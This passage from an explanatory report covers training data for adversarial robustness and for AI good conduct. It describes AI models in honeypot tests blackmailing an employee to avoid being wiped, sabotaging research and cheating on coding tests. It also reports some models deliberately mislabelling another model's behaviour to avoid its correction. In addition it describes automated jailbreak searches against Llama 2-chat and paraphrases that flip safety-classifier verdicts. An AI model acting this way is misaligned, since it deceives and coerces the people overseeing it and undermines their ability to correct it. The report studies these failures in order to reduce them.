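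Nobody can try every combination of changes, so developers approximate the search. They calculate whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, move every value by 2 in that direction, and cap its total change at 8. After ten rounds, they train the model on the altered image with its original label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for each training step at nine times that of an ordinary one.

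### Why robustness takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem with two classes and many weakly informative measurements. Suppose an input consists of 10,000 measurements, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. A classifier can use one training example from the +1 class as its weights. It multiplies each new measurement by the matching weight, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the total. For new inputs from the +1 class, the total averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the sign is almost always right.

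Now an attacker shifts every measurement by 0.25. The weights are mostly noise, with an average size of 4.07, so the attacker can lower the total by 0.25 × 4.07 × 10,000, or about 10,200. Accuracy falls to roughly half. If the classifier averages four training examples, much of the noise in the weights cancels and their average size drops to 2.15. The same attack then lowers the total by only about 5,400, and the sign is nearly always right again.

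Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of training examples needed to resist attacks of a fixed size grows roughly with the square root of the number of measurements in each input, even where one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. With a hundred times as many measurements, any learning method would need about ten times as many examples.

The gap depends on the kind of data. If every measurement is exactly +1 or −1, the classifier can undo the attack by rounding altered values back, so it needs no more examples than it would without the attack. This may be why handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, are easier to defend than photographs. A network that Schmidt and colleagues trained adversarially got about 90% of attacked digits right. On CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny photographs, their network classified the attacked training images almost perfectly but got only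 47% of attacked test images right, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of this research, also reports that the gap varies with the data distribution.

### Generated images as extra training data

More real photographs improve robustness, but they may be unavailable or unsuitable. Researchers had been taking extra images from a large web collection that its owners later withdrew because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* that generated images could be used instead. They trained an image generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, used the classifier to label the generator's new images, and then trained a robust classifier on the original and generated images.

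Accuracy under a strong combination of attacks rose to 66.10%. The best earlier models reached 57.14% without outside data and 65.87% with it. The generator was trained only on the original 50,000 photographs. The method can still work because ordinary accuracy takes fewer examples than robustness, so the original set can be large enough to train an ordinary classifier that labels the generated images well, even if it is too small to train a robust one. Only one generation of models produced the images, so errors don't accumulate as they do in model collapse.

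Even very poor generated images improved robustness slightly. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class and drew blurry samples from it. Mixing these with real images raised accuracy under attack by up to 0.93 points, with the best result at 80% real images, but reduced it when less than 50% of the images were real. Lee and colleagues had also improved robustness by using unrelated pictures with uninformative labels. According to Gowal and colleagues' theory, a model with enough capacity can benefit from unrealistic images if the classifier that labels them is accurate on real images, the generated images are rarely adversarial examples for that classifier, and the generator has some chance of producing any realistic image. For a model with limited capacity, the generated distribution has to match the real one.

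Better generators can supply a larger share of the training data. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) found in a preliminary experiment that 30% real and 70% generated images worked best. It aimed for certified robustness, a proof that no permitted alteration changes the classifier's answer. Bartoldson and colleagues used one real image for every seven generated ones, and a model they trained on generated images alone still reached 71.7%. These experiments differ in other ways, but the pattern matches the estimation example with the furniture retailer, where data closer to the target could safely make up a larger share.

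### How far more images and larger models can go

To find out what limits robustness, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images from seven sources of different quality. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the features of generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match. One of their formulas for the loss was

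L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. A larger model reduces the first term and more images reduce the second. Nothing in training reduces E, and poorer images raise both B and E.

The best way to divide training compute between model size and number of images also depends on image quality. With the worst images, the best use of ten times as much compute was to make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as many images. With good images, the best increases were 3.6 times for model size and 2.7 times for the number of images. Earlier developers had used models that were too large for their datasets. A 79-million-parameter network trained on more images scored 71.59% under attack, about one percentage point higher than the previous best network of its type, which had 267 million parameters and used the same training compute.

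Their largest run reached 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. The formulas predict that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with further scaling, and that reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs. The exact plateau is uncertain because the forecast extends far beyond the observed accuracies.

Some of the remaining error may come from the test images themselves. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 altered images that the best model misclassified. Based on their answers, 727 no longer showed a recognisable object of the labelled class. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. If the people are credited with every image the model got right, their average accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. This is limited support for the prediction, because only three people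 took part and they never saw the other 7,371 images. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the model's accuracy to 79.49%, and training on such images would teach a model wrong labels.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied how the amount of training data affects the robustness of standard models, which are not adversarially trained on generated images. They tested 36 models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, on visible changes such as altered colours, overlaid shapes, new backgrounds and blur. The attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassified after a change, fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data. But the models trained on more data were usually also larger. When the researchers separated the two effects, a tenfold increase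 in data lowered the rate by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 12.5.

The two sets of results are compatible. Bartoldson and colleagues added images to training that targeted the same attack they tested, while most images in a large web collection do little to prepare a model for overlaid triangles. How the images are selected probably matters too. The most robust of the 36 models, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many did slightly worse. The models also differ in design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of selection.

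### Using what the image generator has learned

Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and in the process they form internal representations of what an image contains. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, February 2026) uses these representations as well as the generated images. Its method rewards the classifier during adversarial training for representing an attacked image much as a frozen diffusion model represents the original with a little noise added. The table shows results on CIFAR-10. The "trained" attack limits the change to each colour value, as in training, while the "untrained" attack limits the total change across the image.

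| Generated images | Diffusion representations | Unaltered images | Trained attack | Untrained attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 84.62% | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| None | Yes | 89.18% | 57.71% | 66.10% |
| 1 million | No | 91.12% | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| 1 million | Yes | 92.32% | 64.09% | 69.19% |
| 20 million | No | 92.44% | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| 20 million | Yes | 93.17% | 67.86% | 71.77% |

Generated images gave most of the improvement, though the runs with more of them were also longer, and the runs with none used a slightly different network. With 20 million images, the new method raised accuracy by 0.73 points on unaltered images and by 0.55 points under the attack used in training. These gains are small but appeared with every network and dataset tested. With 1 million images, training the ordinary method for twice as long raised accuracy under attack to 63.96%, almost as much as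 the new method did.

Training on noisy images doesn't explain the benefit. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model's representations with those of a classifier trained on noisy images, accuracy under attack fell to 62.62%, below the ordinary method's 63.35%.

### New kinds of alteration

Robustness to one alteration often carries over to close variants. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of an image classifier on photographs, half of them covered by a faint pattern of coloured shapes. One copy was trained on only a single pattern of triangles. Attacks using shapes with 5 and 20 sides then succeeded less than 16% of the time against all three copies, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% against the original classifier. The copies also resisted rotated patterns and stronger overlays, but they did not resist new colours well, even when training had included two colour schemes.

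The results for small pixel changes are mixed. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the existing method IKL raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 67.31% to 67.75% under the attack used in training, but lowered it from 70.25% to 69.61% under an attack not used in training. On ImageNet, generated images helped one network against both attacks. For another network, they raised accuracy under the attack used in training from 51.62% to 54.88% but lowered it under the other attack from 53.26% to 50.75%. Adding the diffusion representations raised this network's accuracy under the other attack to 55.81%.

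None of this shows that the same training helps with natural shifts, such as photographs from another country. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains classifiers against one kind of attack and tests them on 23 kinds of perturbation. It repeats Taori and colleagues' warning about natural shifts, at least for models trained from scratch.

### Does generated text strengthen a shortcut?

A colour value in an image can change by 8 without anyone noticing, but even a small edit to text is visible and can change its meaning. For example, changing "opened" to "unopened" adds two letters and may reverse the correct decision on a refund. Researchers therefore often test whether a model depends on superficial features of the wording.

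Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested whether training on generated text makes a model rely more on such a shortcut. They used MultiNLI, a dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A model can do well by guessing "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. HANS, the shortcut test described earlier, contains pairs for which that guess is wrong. For example, "the shop refunded the customer" doesn't imply "the customer refunded the shop".

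They expected generated examples to be less varied than human ones and so to strengthen the shortcut, which would raise scores on MultiNLI but lower them on HANS.

The researchers prepared six versions of Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, by training them on between 0 and 391,722 MultiNLI examples. They also trained a separate copy to write new examples, and it produced about 1.8 million, which they filtered only for format. Each version then received further training on one of three kinds of data, in sets of 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 examples:

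- original MultiNLI examples
- a random sample of the generated examples
- generated examples chosen so that every "implies" pair had complete word overlap and no other pair did

For the versions with little earlier training, a large enough set of generated examples improved MultiNLI scores about as much as original examples did, while the well-trained versions gained little from either. Only the version that had started with 20,000 examples clearly showed the expected combination of a higher MultiNLI score and a lower HANS score. HANS scores also fell noticeably in the version with the most earlier training, but unevenly as the amount of generated data changed. In most settings, original data raised HANS scores more than generated data did, or lowered them less.

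The deliberately biased data gave the worst results in almost every test. Accuracy fell towards zero on HANS pairs with complete overlap where the correct answer was not "implies".

The proportions of overlapping pairs help explain the difference:

| Correct answer | Overlap in original data | Overlap in generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Implies | 1.64% | 3.85% |
| Neither | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| Contradicts | 0.13% | 0.24% |

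Overlap was about twice as common in the generated data, but it predicted the answer only slightly better. If each answer is equally frequent, guessing "implies" for an overlapping pair is right 90% of the time in the original data and 91% in the generated data. In the biased sets, that guess is always right. To judge whether generated text will strengthen a shortcut, a developer should therefore check both how often the feature appears and how well it predicts the answer.

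This is good evidence that ordinary generated data need not make a model rely much more on a shortcut, but it covers one small model and one kind of shortcut. Zhang and Pavlick also note that they trained in two stages, whereas developers often mix original and generated data in a single run.

Other post-training experiments fit the same explanation. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared training data with a misleading pattern at levels of 10% and 90%. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90%, and none of the three training methods tested was best in every case.

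### Paraphrases for safety classifiers

Many chatbots rely on a second model to judge whether a reply is safe. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) found that rewording a reply could reverse the judgement. One classifier gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, below the 0.5 needed to count as safe.

The remedy needs no human labels. A small language model paraphrases each reply and discards versions whose meaning seems to have changed. The classifier scores the remaining versions, and training moves these scores towards a common target. Using the mean as the target reduced reversals the most, but partly by raising scores in general, so the classifier called more replies safe and became less accurate.

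Pinneri and Louizos therefore made the target depend on how the scores are distributed. If a few versions score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.95. The mean is 0.48, but the new target is 0.25, so the two high scores don't pull the others up. If a few versions score much lower than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th.

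The table shows results before and after training. The flip rate is the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase reverses the classifier's judgement. The last column covers replies that the classifier had confidently labelled safe, paraphrased in styles absent from training, including legal language and pirate talk.

| Classifier | Average flip rate | Accuracy on a safety benchmark | Flip rate in new styles |
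|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

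Consistency improved in all six classifiers and accuracy in five. Both measures matter because a classifier can be consistently wrong. ShieldGemma, for example, became much more consistent but was still wrong about half the time. The average flip rate gives equal weight to replies scored as confidently safe, confidently unsafe and ambiguous, however many fall into each group. The flip rate for confidently safe replies in familiar styles was below 1% even before training.

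The gains carried over only partly to new styles. Among replies that the classifiers had confidently called unsafe, flips became rarer in all six new styles, which matters because those flips let harmful text through. Among replies they had confidently called safe, flips became more common in three of the styles.

Training also cut calibration error by up to 40%. A well-calibrated classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct confidence, cut ShieldGemma's flip rate for ambiguous replies from 50% to 3%, which Pinneri and Louizos take as a sign that better calibration also reduces flips. But temperature scaling leaves every score on the same side of 0.5, so it can't prevent any flips and only changes which replies count as ambiguous.

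Some paraphrases changed the original meaning. "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" counted as equivalent, although the second would let in people with permission. Only 64% of the pairs the filtering model accepted were close enough in meaning, according to human ratings. A much stricter setting raised this to 92% but also rejected most of the good paraphrases.

### Training on generated adversarial prompts

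Paraphrases represent ordinary variation in wording, but an attacker searches for any prompt that makes the model fail. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) automated this search. One language model repeatedly rewrote prompts, another judged how unsafe the target model's replies were, and the system saved the most effective prompt in each of many categories. Saving prompts by category kept the search from producing only variations of one attack.

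About 92% of the saved prompts succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B. Samvelyan fine-tuned the model on 1,200 of them, each paired with a safe refusal, and tested it on 300 others from separate runs of the search. The success rate fell to 0.3%. For a different attack method, tested on another set of harmful requests, it fell from 14% to zero. The model's scores on maths and general knowledge dropped by less than one point.

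But when Samvelyan ran the search again on the trained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. The held-out prompts came from a search against the old model, so they measured resistance to that model's weaknesses, while the new search could find weaknesses that remained after training. The 39% is therefore the better estimate of how often a persistent attacker could succeed. Samvelyan expects further rounds of searching and training to lower it.

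### What the shop can do

The shop should start by listing the alterations it expects, such as typing errors, rewording, missing details and attempts to talk the model into a refund. It can generate examples of each, but staff should check a sample to make sure the correct reply hasn't changed. If it has, the example is still useful with a new reply.

The shop should then look for shortcuts in the finished training set. If 95% of the emails containing "unopened" lead to a refund, generating more in the same proportions would not change that figure. The shop should instead add emails about unopened products that arrived too late or came from another retailer.

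The shop should keep at least one kind of alteration out of training, so that it can test whether the gains extend to alterations the model hasn't seen. For deliberate attacks, it should search again for ones that work against each newly trained model. Even if 300 old attacks all fail, the true success rate of such attacks could still be about 1%, and new attacks may succeed much more often. The shop also needs to test the model on genuine requests, because a model trained only to refuse suspicious emails may start refusing honest customers.

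## Training good conduct that carries over to new situations

Even when nobody attacks it, a model can misbehave by finding a dishonest way to reach a goal. If the shop tells its model to keep refund costs low and lets it edit orders, the model could change a delivery date so that a claim looks late. Developers can't list every such opportunity in advance, so they need training whose effects carry over to new ones. In this section, "out-of-distribution" data means data unlike the situations in which developers test the model.

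Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced serious misconduct in its Claude models and which training data worked best.

### The tests and the suspected cause

The tests, known as honeypots, give a model a goal and a tempting but clearly wrong way to reach it. In one simulation, the model handles a company's email. The emails show that an employee called Kyle is about to have the model wiped, and that he is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose him unless he cancels the wipe. In other tests, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

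In 2025, models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes resorted to blackmail in a scenario involving email. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: safety training might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour, other training might have taught it, or safety training might have failed to cover such situations. They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools, so it gave the model little guidance for acting on its own. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction.

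Three findings support this explanation, but none is conclusive. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, but good examples could reduce it whatever the original cause. Misconduct also fell during later RL, which counts against the idea that training was causing it, but that run used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so a harmful effect from training on other skills remains possible.

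### Refusals, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misconduct by training on scenarios like those in the tests. They generated the scenarios, had Claude respond, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did nothing wrong. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%.

They then improved the answers by adding an instruction to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) while generating them, for example to be open about uncertainty and firmly opposed to deception. They removed the instruction before training. The model behaved well with or without the instruction, but was more likely to explain its ethical reasons with it. In one transcript generated without the instruction, an AI that assesses ship damage writes mostly about vessel safety and adds that it won't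 sabotage its rival. In another, generated with the instruction, an AI tempted to falsify performance data lists its duties, objects that the comparison with its rival is unfair, and plans to raise this through proper channels. Training on the best set of answers generated with an added instruction reduced misconduct to about 3%.

The third dataset was much less like the tests. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the model only has to answer. In one example, a security architect at a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

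| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on a test-like dataset 28 times its size. It also gave the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct.

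Training on test-like scenarios also makes the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the scenarios, but it does show that a model can almost never misbehave on a familiar test and still misbehave elsewhere.

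Training on examples of harmless actions can also make a model less safe. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found that training on harmless tool-use examples without written reasoning raised one model's rate of leaking confidential information from 4.6% to 15.5%.

### How Anthropic generated the advice

The process draws on Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. It has six steps:

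1. Divide the constitution into smaller sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem with fairly high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the draft and make it more realistic, for instance by removing background that a real person would leave out.
5. Have Claude answer, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
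6. Show Claude the whole exchange and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section better.

Kutasov and colleagues repeated the process without certain steps. Leaving out step 4 raised misconduct from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6, so that the model trained on advice with unrevised answers, raised it to 19%, little better than no extra training. Most of the benefit therefore came from rewriting the answers.

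Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its own training data for this experiment, so the improvement didn't depend on a stronger teacher. The model could already write better answers when given the relevant principles and a chance to revise, and training made it behave more like that without either.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated texts that resemble pretraining data, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided these into several thousand subtypes and wrote several documents for each subtype. Another copy of Claude rewrote every document, and a final check removed those that didn't fit the constitution.

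They trained a base model on these documents, then on ordinary chat so that it could hold a conversation. Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large, well-constructed set with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the 1% for advice, because that experiment began with a finished Claude model that misbehaved much less often.

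The stories showed AIs acting well and described their thoughts. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories also showed the AI setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism, but Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work.

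Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information rewritten as questions and answers. They still described Claude's beliefs more accurately than they expressed those beliefs as their own, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Unused tools and later reinforcement learning

Small changes to RL environments also helped. Anthropic's existing safety environments mostly contained little beyond a harmful request. Kutasov and colleagues left the request unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task. Misconduct on the honeypots fell faster when training included these environments. The post's introduction describes the reduction as substantial, but its results section describes the improvement as small but significant, which is the safer description. Because the tools and system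 prompts changed together, the improvement may not be due to the tools alone.

To test whether the gains would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a model the size of Claude Haiku. One had only ordinary fine-tuning, and the other three had trained on constitution documents followed by different kinds of chat. All four then went through RL for harmlessness. The versions trained on documents kept their advantage and continued to improve.

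This is good evidence that safety-focused RL doesn't erase the gains, but the test was lenient because the later training encouraged the same conduct. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

### Teaching the specification first

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, developed through Anthropic's fellowship programme. A model specification describes how a developer wants a model to behave. Midtraining takes place between pretraining and fine-tuning, and here it uses synthetic documents that discuss the specification and give reasons for the desired behaviour. Fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of that behaviour.

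In their simplest experiment, they gave each of two copies of Llama 3.1 8B a different set of documents explaining the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One set said that the model valued affordable things, and the other said that it valued American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable options in areas such as art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. The conversations were compatible with either value, and the documents influenced which one the model learned.

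Li and colleagues then used the honeypot tests. Their specification explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations without tools, so they differed greatly from the tests.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5 32B | Misconduct, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
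| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5 and a much smaller one to Qwen3. When Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 conversations, fine-tuning Qwen3 with written reasoning alone worked as well as adding the documents. Documents may therefore be most useful when good fine-tuning examples are scarce.

Li and colleagues tested the value of reasons more directly by writing three specifications around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the explained version. Each had the same amount of training data. Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at preventing the model from twisting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this behaviour fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.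 This supports teaching reasons, but it also shows that more detailed rules can improve behaviour in new situations.

### Results from other developers

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapted both methods for Gemini 3 Flash. The chat data consisted of single-turn advice, while the four tests put the model in different situations, such as acting as a therapist for a delusional client or using tools under pressure to perform. Training on the advice chats produced mild to significant improvements on all four tests, and training on the documents improved results on most of them.

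The team spent weeks working with documents without any benefit, and often damaged the model's other abilities. It recommends using the best available model for critique and rewriting, which is consistent with Anthropic's result for step 6. It also found that examples meant to teach the model to clarify vague requests made it ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Each example looked reasonable by itself, but the dataset contained far too many of them.

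OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported less encouraging results. The researchers used documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that describe AIs choosing good or bad actions. They trained one model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of good examples, another on the same amount of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training that included RL but no safety training.

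The models ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the model trained on bad examples did about as well as the one trained on good examples, and both did at least as well as the third model. On tests with tools, the models' average scores did not differ significantly. These results weaken the idea that fiction about bad AIs explains misconduct, at least for this model. They are weaker evidence against training on Anthropic's documents, because those discuss a full set of principles and are used before fine-tuning on good conduct.

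Another OpenAI team, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), had better results with RL. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The new model did better than one trained on the usual data with the same amount of compute on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. These results suggest that good conduct learned in one field can carry over to others. The experiment didn't compare health conversations with training data closer to the tests, so it doesn't show that distant data is better.

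### Contradictory examples and untaught rules

Baines, Bostock and colleagues independently checked Li and colleagues' results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026). They confirmed the main result for Qwen2.5, where the published model misbehaved 3.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% after fine-tuning alone. For Qwen3, the figures were 10.7% and 14.0%, so the documents added little.

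The cheese result was less reliable. The documents might make a model favour affordable things even without the cheese conversations, so Baines and colleagues calculated how much the two kinds of training achieved together beyond their separate effects:

(both) − (conversations only) − (documents only) + (neither)

If the model chose the affordable option 70%, 45%, 50% and 40% of the time in these four conditions, the combined effect would be 70 − 45 − 50 + 40, or 15 percentage points. The researchers measured this effect for both values in six models. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. They trained each model only once and had to reconstruct some of the original materials, so their setup may partly explain the inconsistency.

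One set of experiments used an invented trading world. A model with about 110 billion parameters learned from documents to assign ships' crews according to a charter rather than by price. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured price reduced this to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so asking about its principles would not have revealed the change.

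In the honeypot tests, documents partly protected against bad examples. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 31% of the time with documents and 65% without them.

Rules that appeared in the documents but not in fine-tuning also transferred unevenly. Training on the documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Removing worked examples of these rules from the documents reduced the gain, which suggests that some of the gain came from examples of the behaviour and not from understanding the charter.

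*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether training on documents could protect a model from the side effects of later training. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests can become dishonest or harmful in other ways. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as an acceptable way to help developers find faults, then used RL to teach it to cheat. The model agreed with the documents when questioned, but it became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without them. Putting a similar message in the prompt during RL prevented the wider misconduct.

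In a further experiment, the model learned from documents to associate cheating with particular ethical views that it had not previously linked to cheating. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations more easily than override old ones. This could also explain part of the disagreement between developers, because a specification may add to what a model has learned in one area and contradict it in another.

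### Distance or better reasons?

Anthropic's experiments changed several things at once. The advice differs from the test-like data in its situations, its length, the principles it covers and the care that went into its answers. Arranging the results by distance and answer quality helps to separate two of these:

| Data | Less careful answers | More careful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Like the tests | 15% (30 million tokens) | about 3% (30 million), 1% (85 million) |
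| Advice to users | 19% (3 million tokens) | about 1% (3 million) |

Better answers greatly reduced misconduct at both distances. With less careful answers, distant data was slightly worse, though there was also much less of it. Distance alone therefore can't explain the low honeypot score. Distance and the rewriting may each help explain the better result on the broader assessment. The comparison is also imperfect because even the less careful answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution.

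A model can also represent two situations similarly even when they look different to a person. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow one value at a time and measured how their adherence to other values changed. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted these changes, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity of the model's internal activity as it processed examples of each value predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45. These experiments compared values rather than situations, but they are a reason to doubt any claim about the distance between situations that rests on surface wording.

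A better experiment would apply the same ethical principles in three settings: a user asks for advice, an AI faces a dilemma in conversation, and an AI faces a dilemma while using tools. Each setting would have three sets of answers: one that only makes the right choice, one that also gives reasons, and one padded with irrelevant detail to match the length of the answers with reasons. The same model would write and revise all nine datasets, which would have equal numbers of tokens and examples. Researchers would then train several model families on each dataset, repeat the runs with different random seeds, and test the models on situations unlike any of the three settings. If advice still produced the best results when the answers were equally good, the distance between the training and test situations would explain part of the benefit. If all three settings produced similar results, the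 quality of the answers would be the better explanation.

Independent researchers should choose those final tests, because Anthropic developed the method, the data and most of the evaluations for its own models, and could adjust the data after seeing the honeypot scores. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures and found them in models from several developers, including later Claude models. Some Claude models knowingly mislabelled another model's behaviour because they expected an honest label to train away conduct they approved of. These results show that a model can use ethical reasons to justify deceiving the people it works for, so training should also teach it to object openly or decline. They don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use, or that training on reasons caused them.

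### What the shop can do

The shop should first write down the conduct it wants and the reasons for it. For example, its model should never alter a record to avoid a refund, because customers and staff need to trust the records. It can then generate a few thousand requests for advice, such as a warehouse manager asking whether to backdate a late delivery. The larger model should revise each answer with the relevant principle in its prompt, and staff should check a sample for repeated patterns as well as mistakes.

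It should also search its existing data for contradictions. If 2% of its 20,000 staff replies break the rules, the data contains 400 examples of the wrong conduct, and the crew experiment suggests that a share this small can matter.

To find out whether the training worked, the shop should give the model simulated access to orders and a target it could meet by cheating. Asking the model to recite the policy won't show this. The shop should keep the test scenarios out of the training data and run the test again after the last stage of training.

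## Checking for faults passed on by the generating model

Developers can choose data to teach a model good conduct, but the model can also pick up unintended traits from the model that wrote the data. If the shop's larger model favoured one brand of kettle, the small model might learn the same preference from replies that never mention the brand. In most experiments on this effect, a near-copy of the student model wrote the training data. The data is therefore close to the student's own output, but it is far from the situations in which the trait appears.

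### A preference passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues named the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in revised form in 2026. Their main experiment works like this:

1. A model receives a standing instruction to love owls, which makes it the teacher.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. In the original experiments, it removed 23% to 38% of them.
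4. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists without seeing the instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal and compare its answers with those of a control student, which trained on numbers from a model without the instruction.

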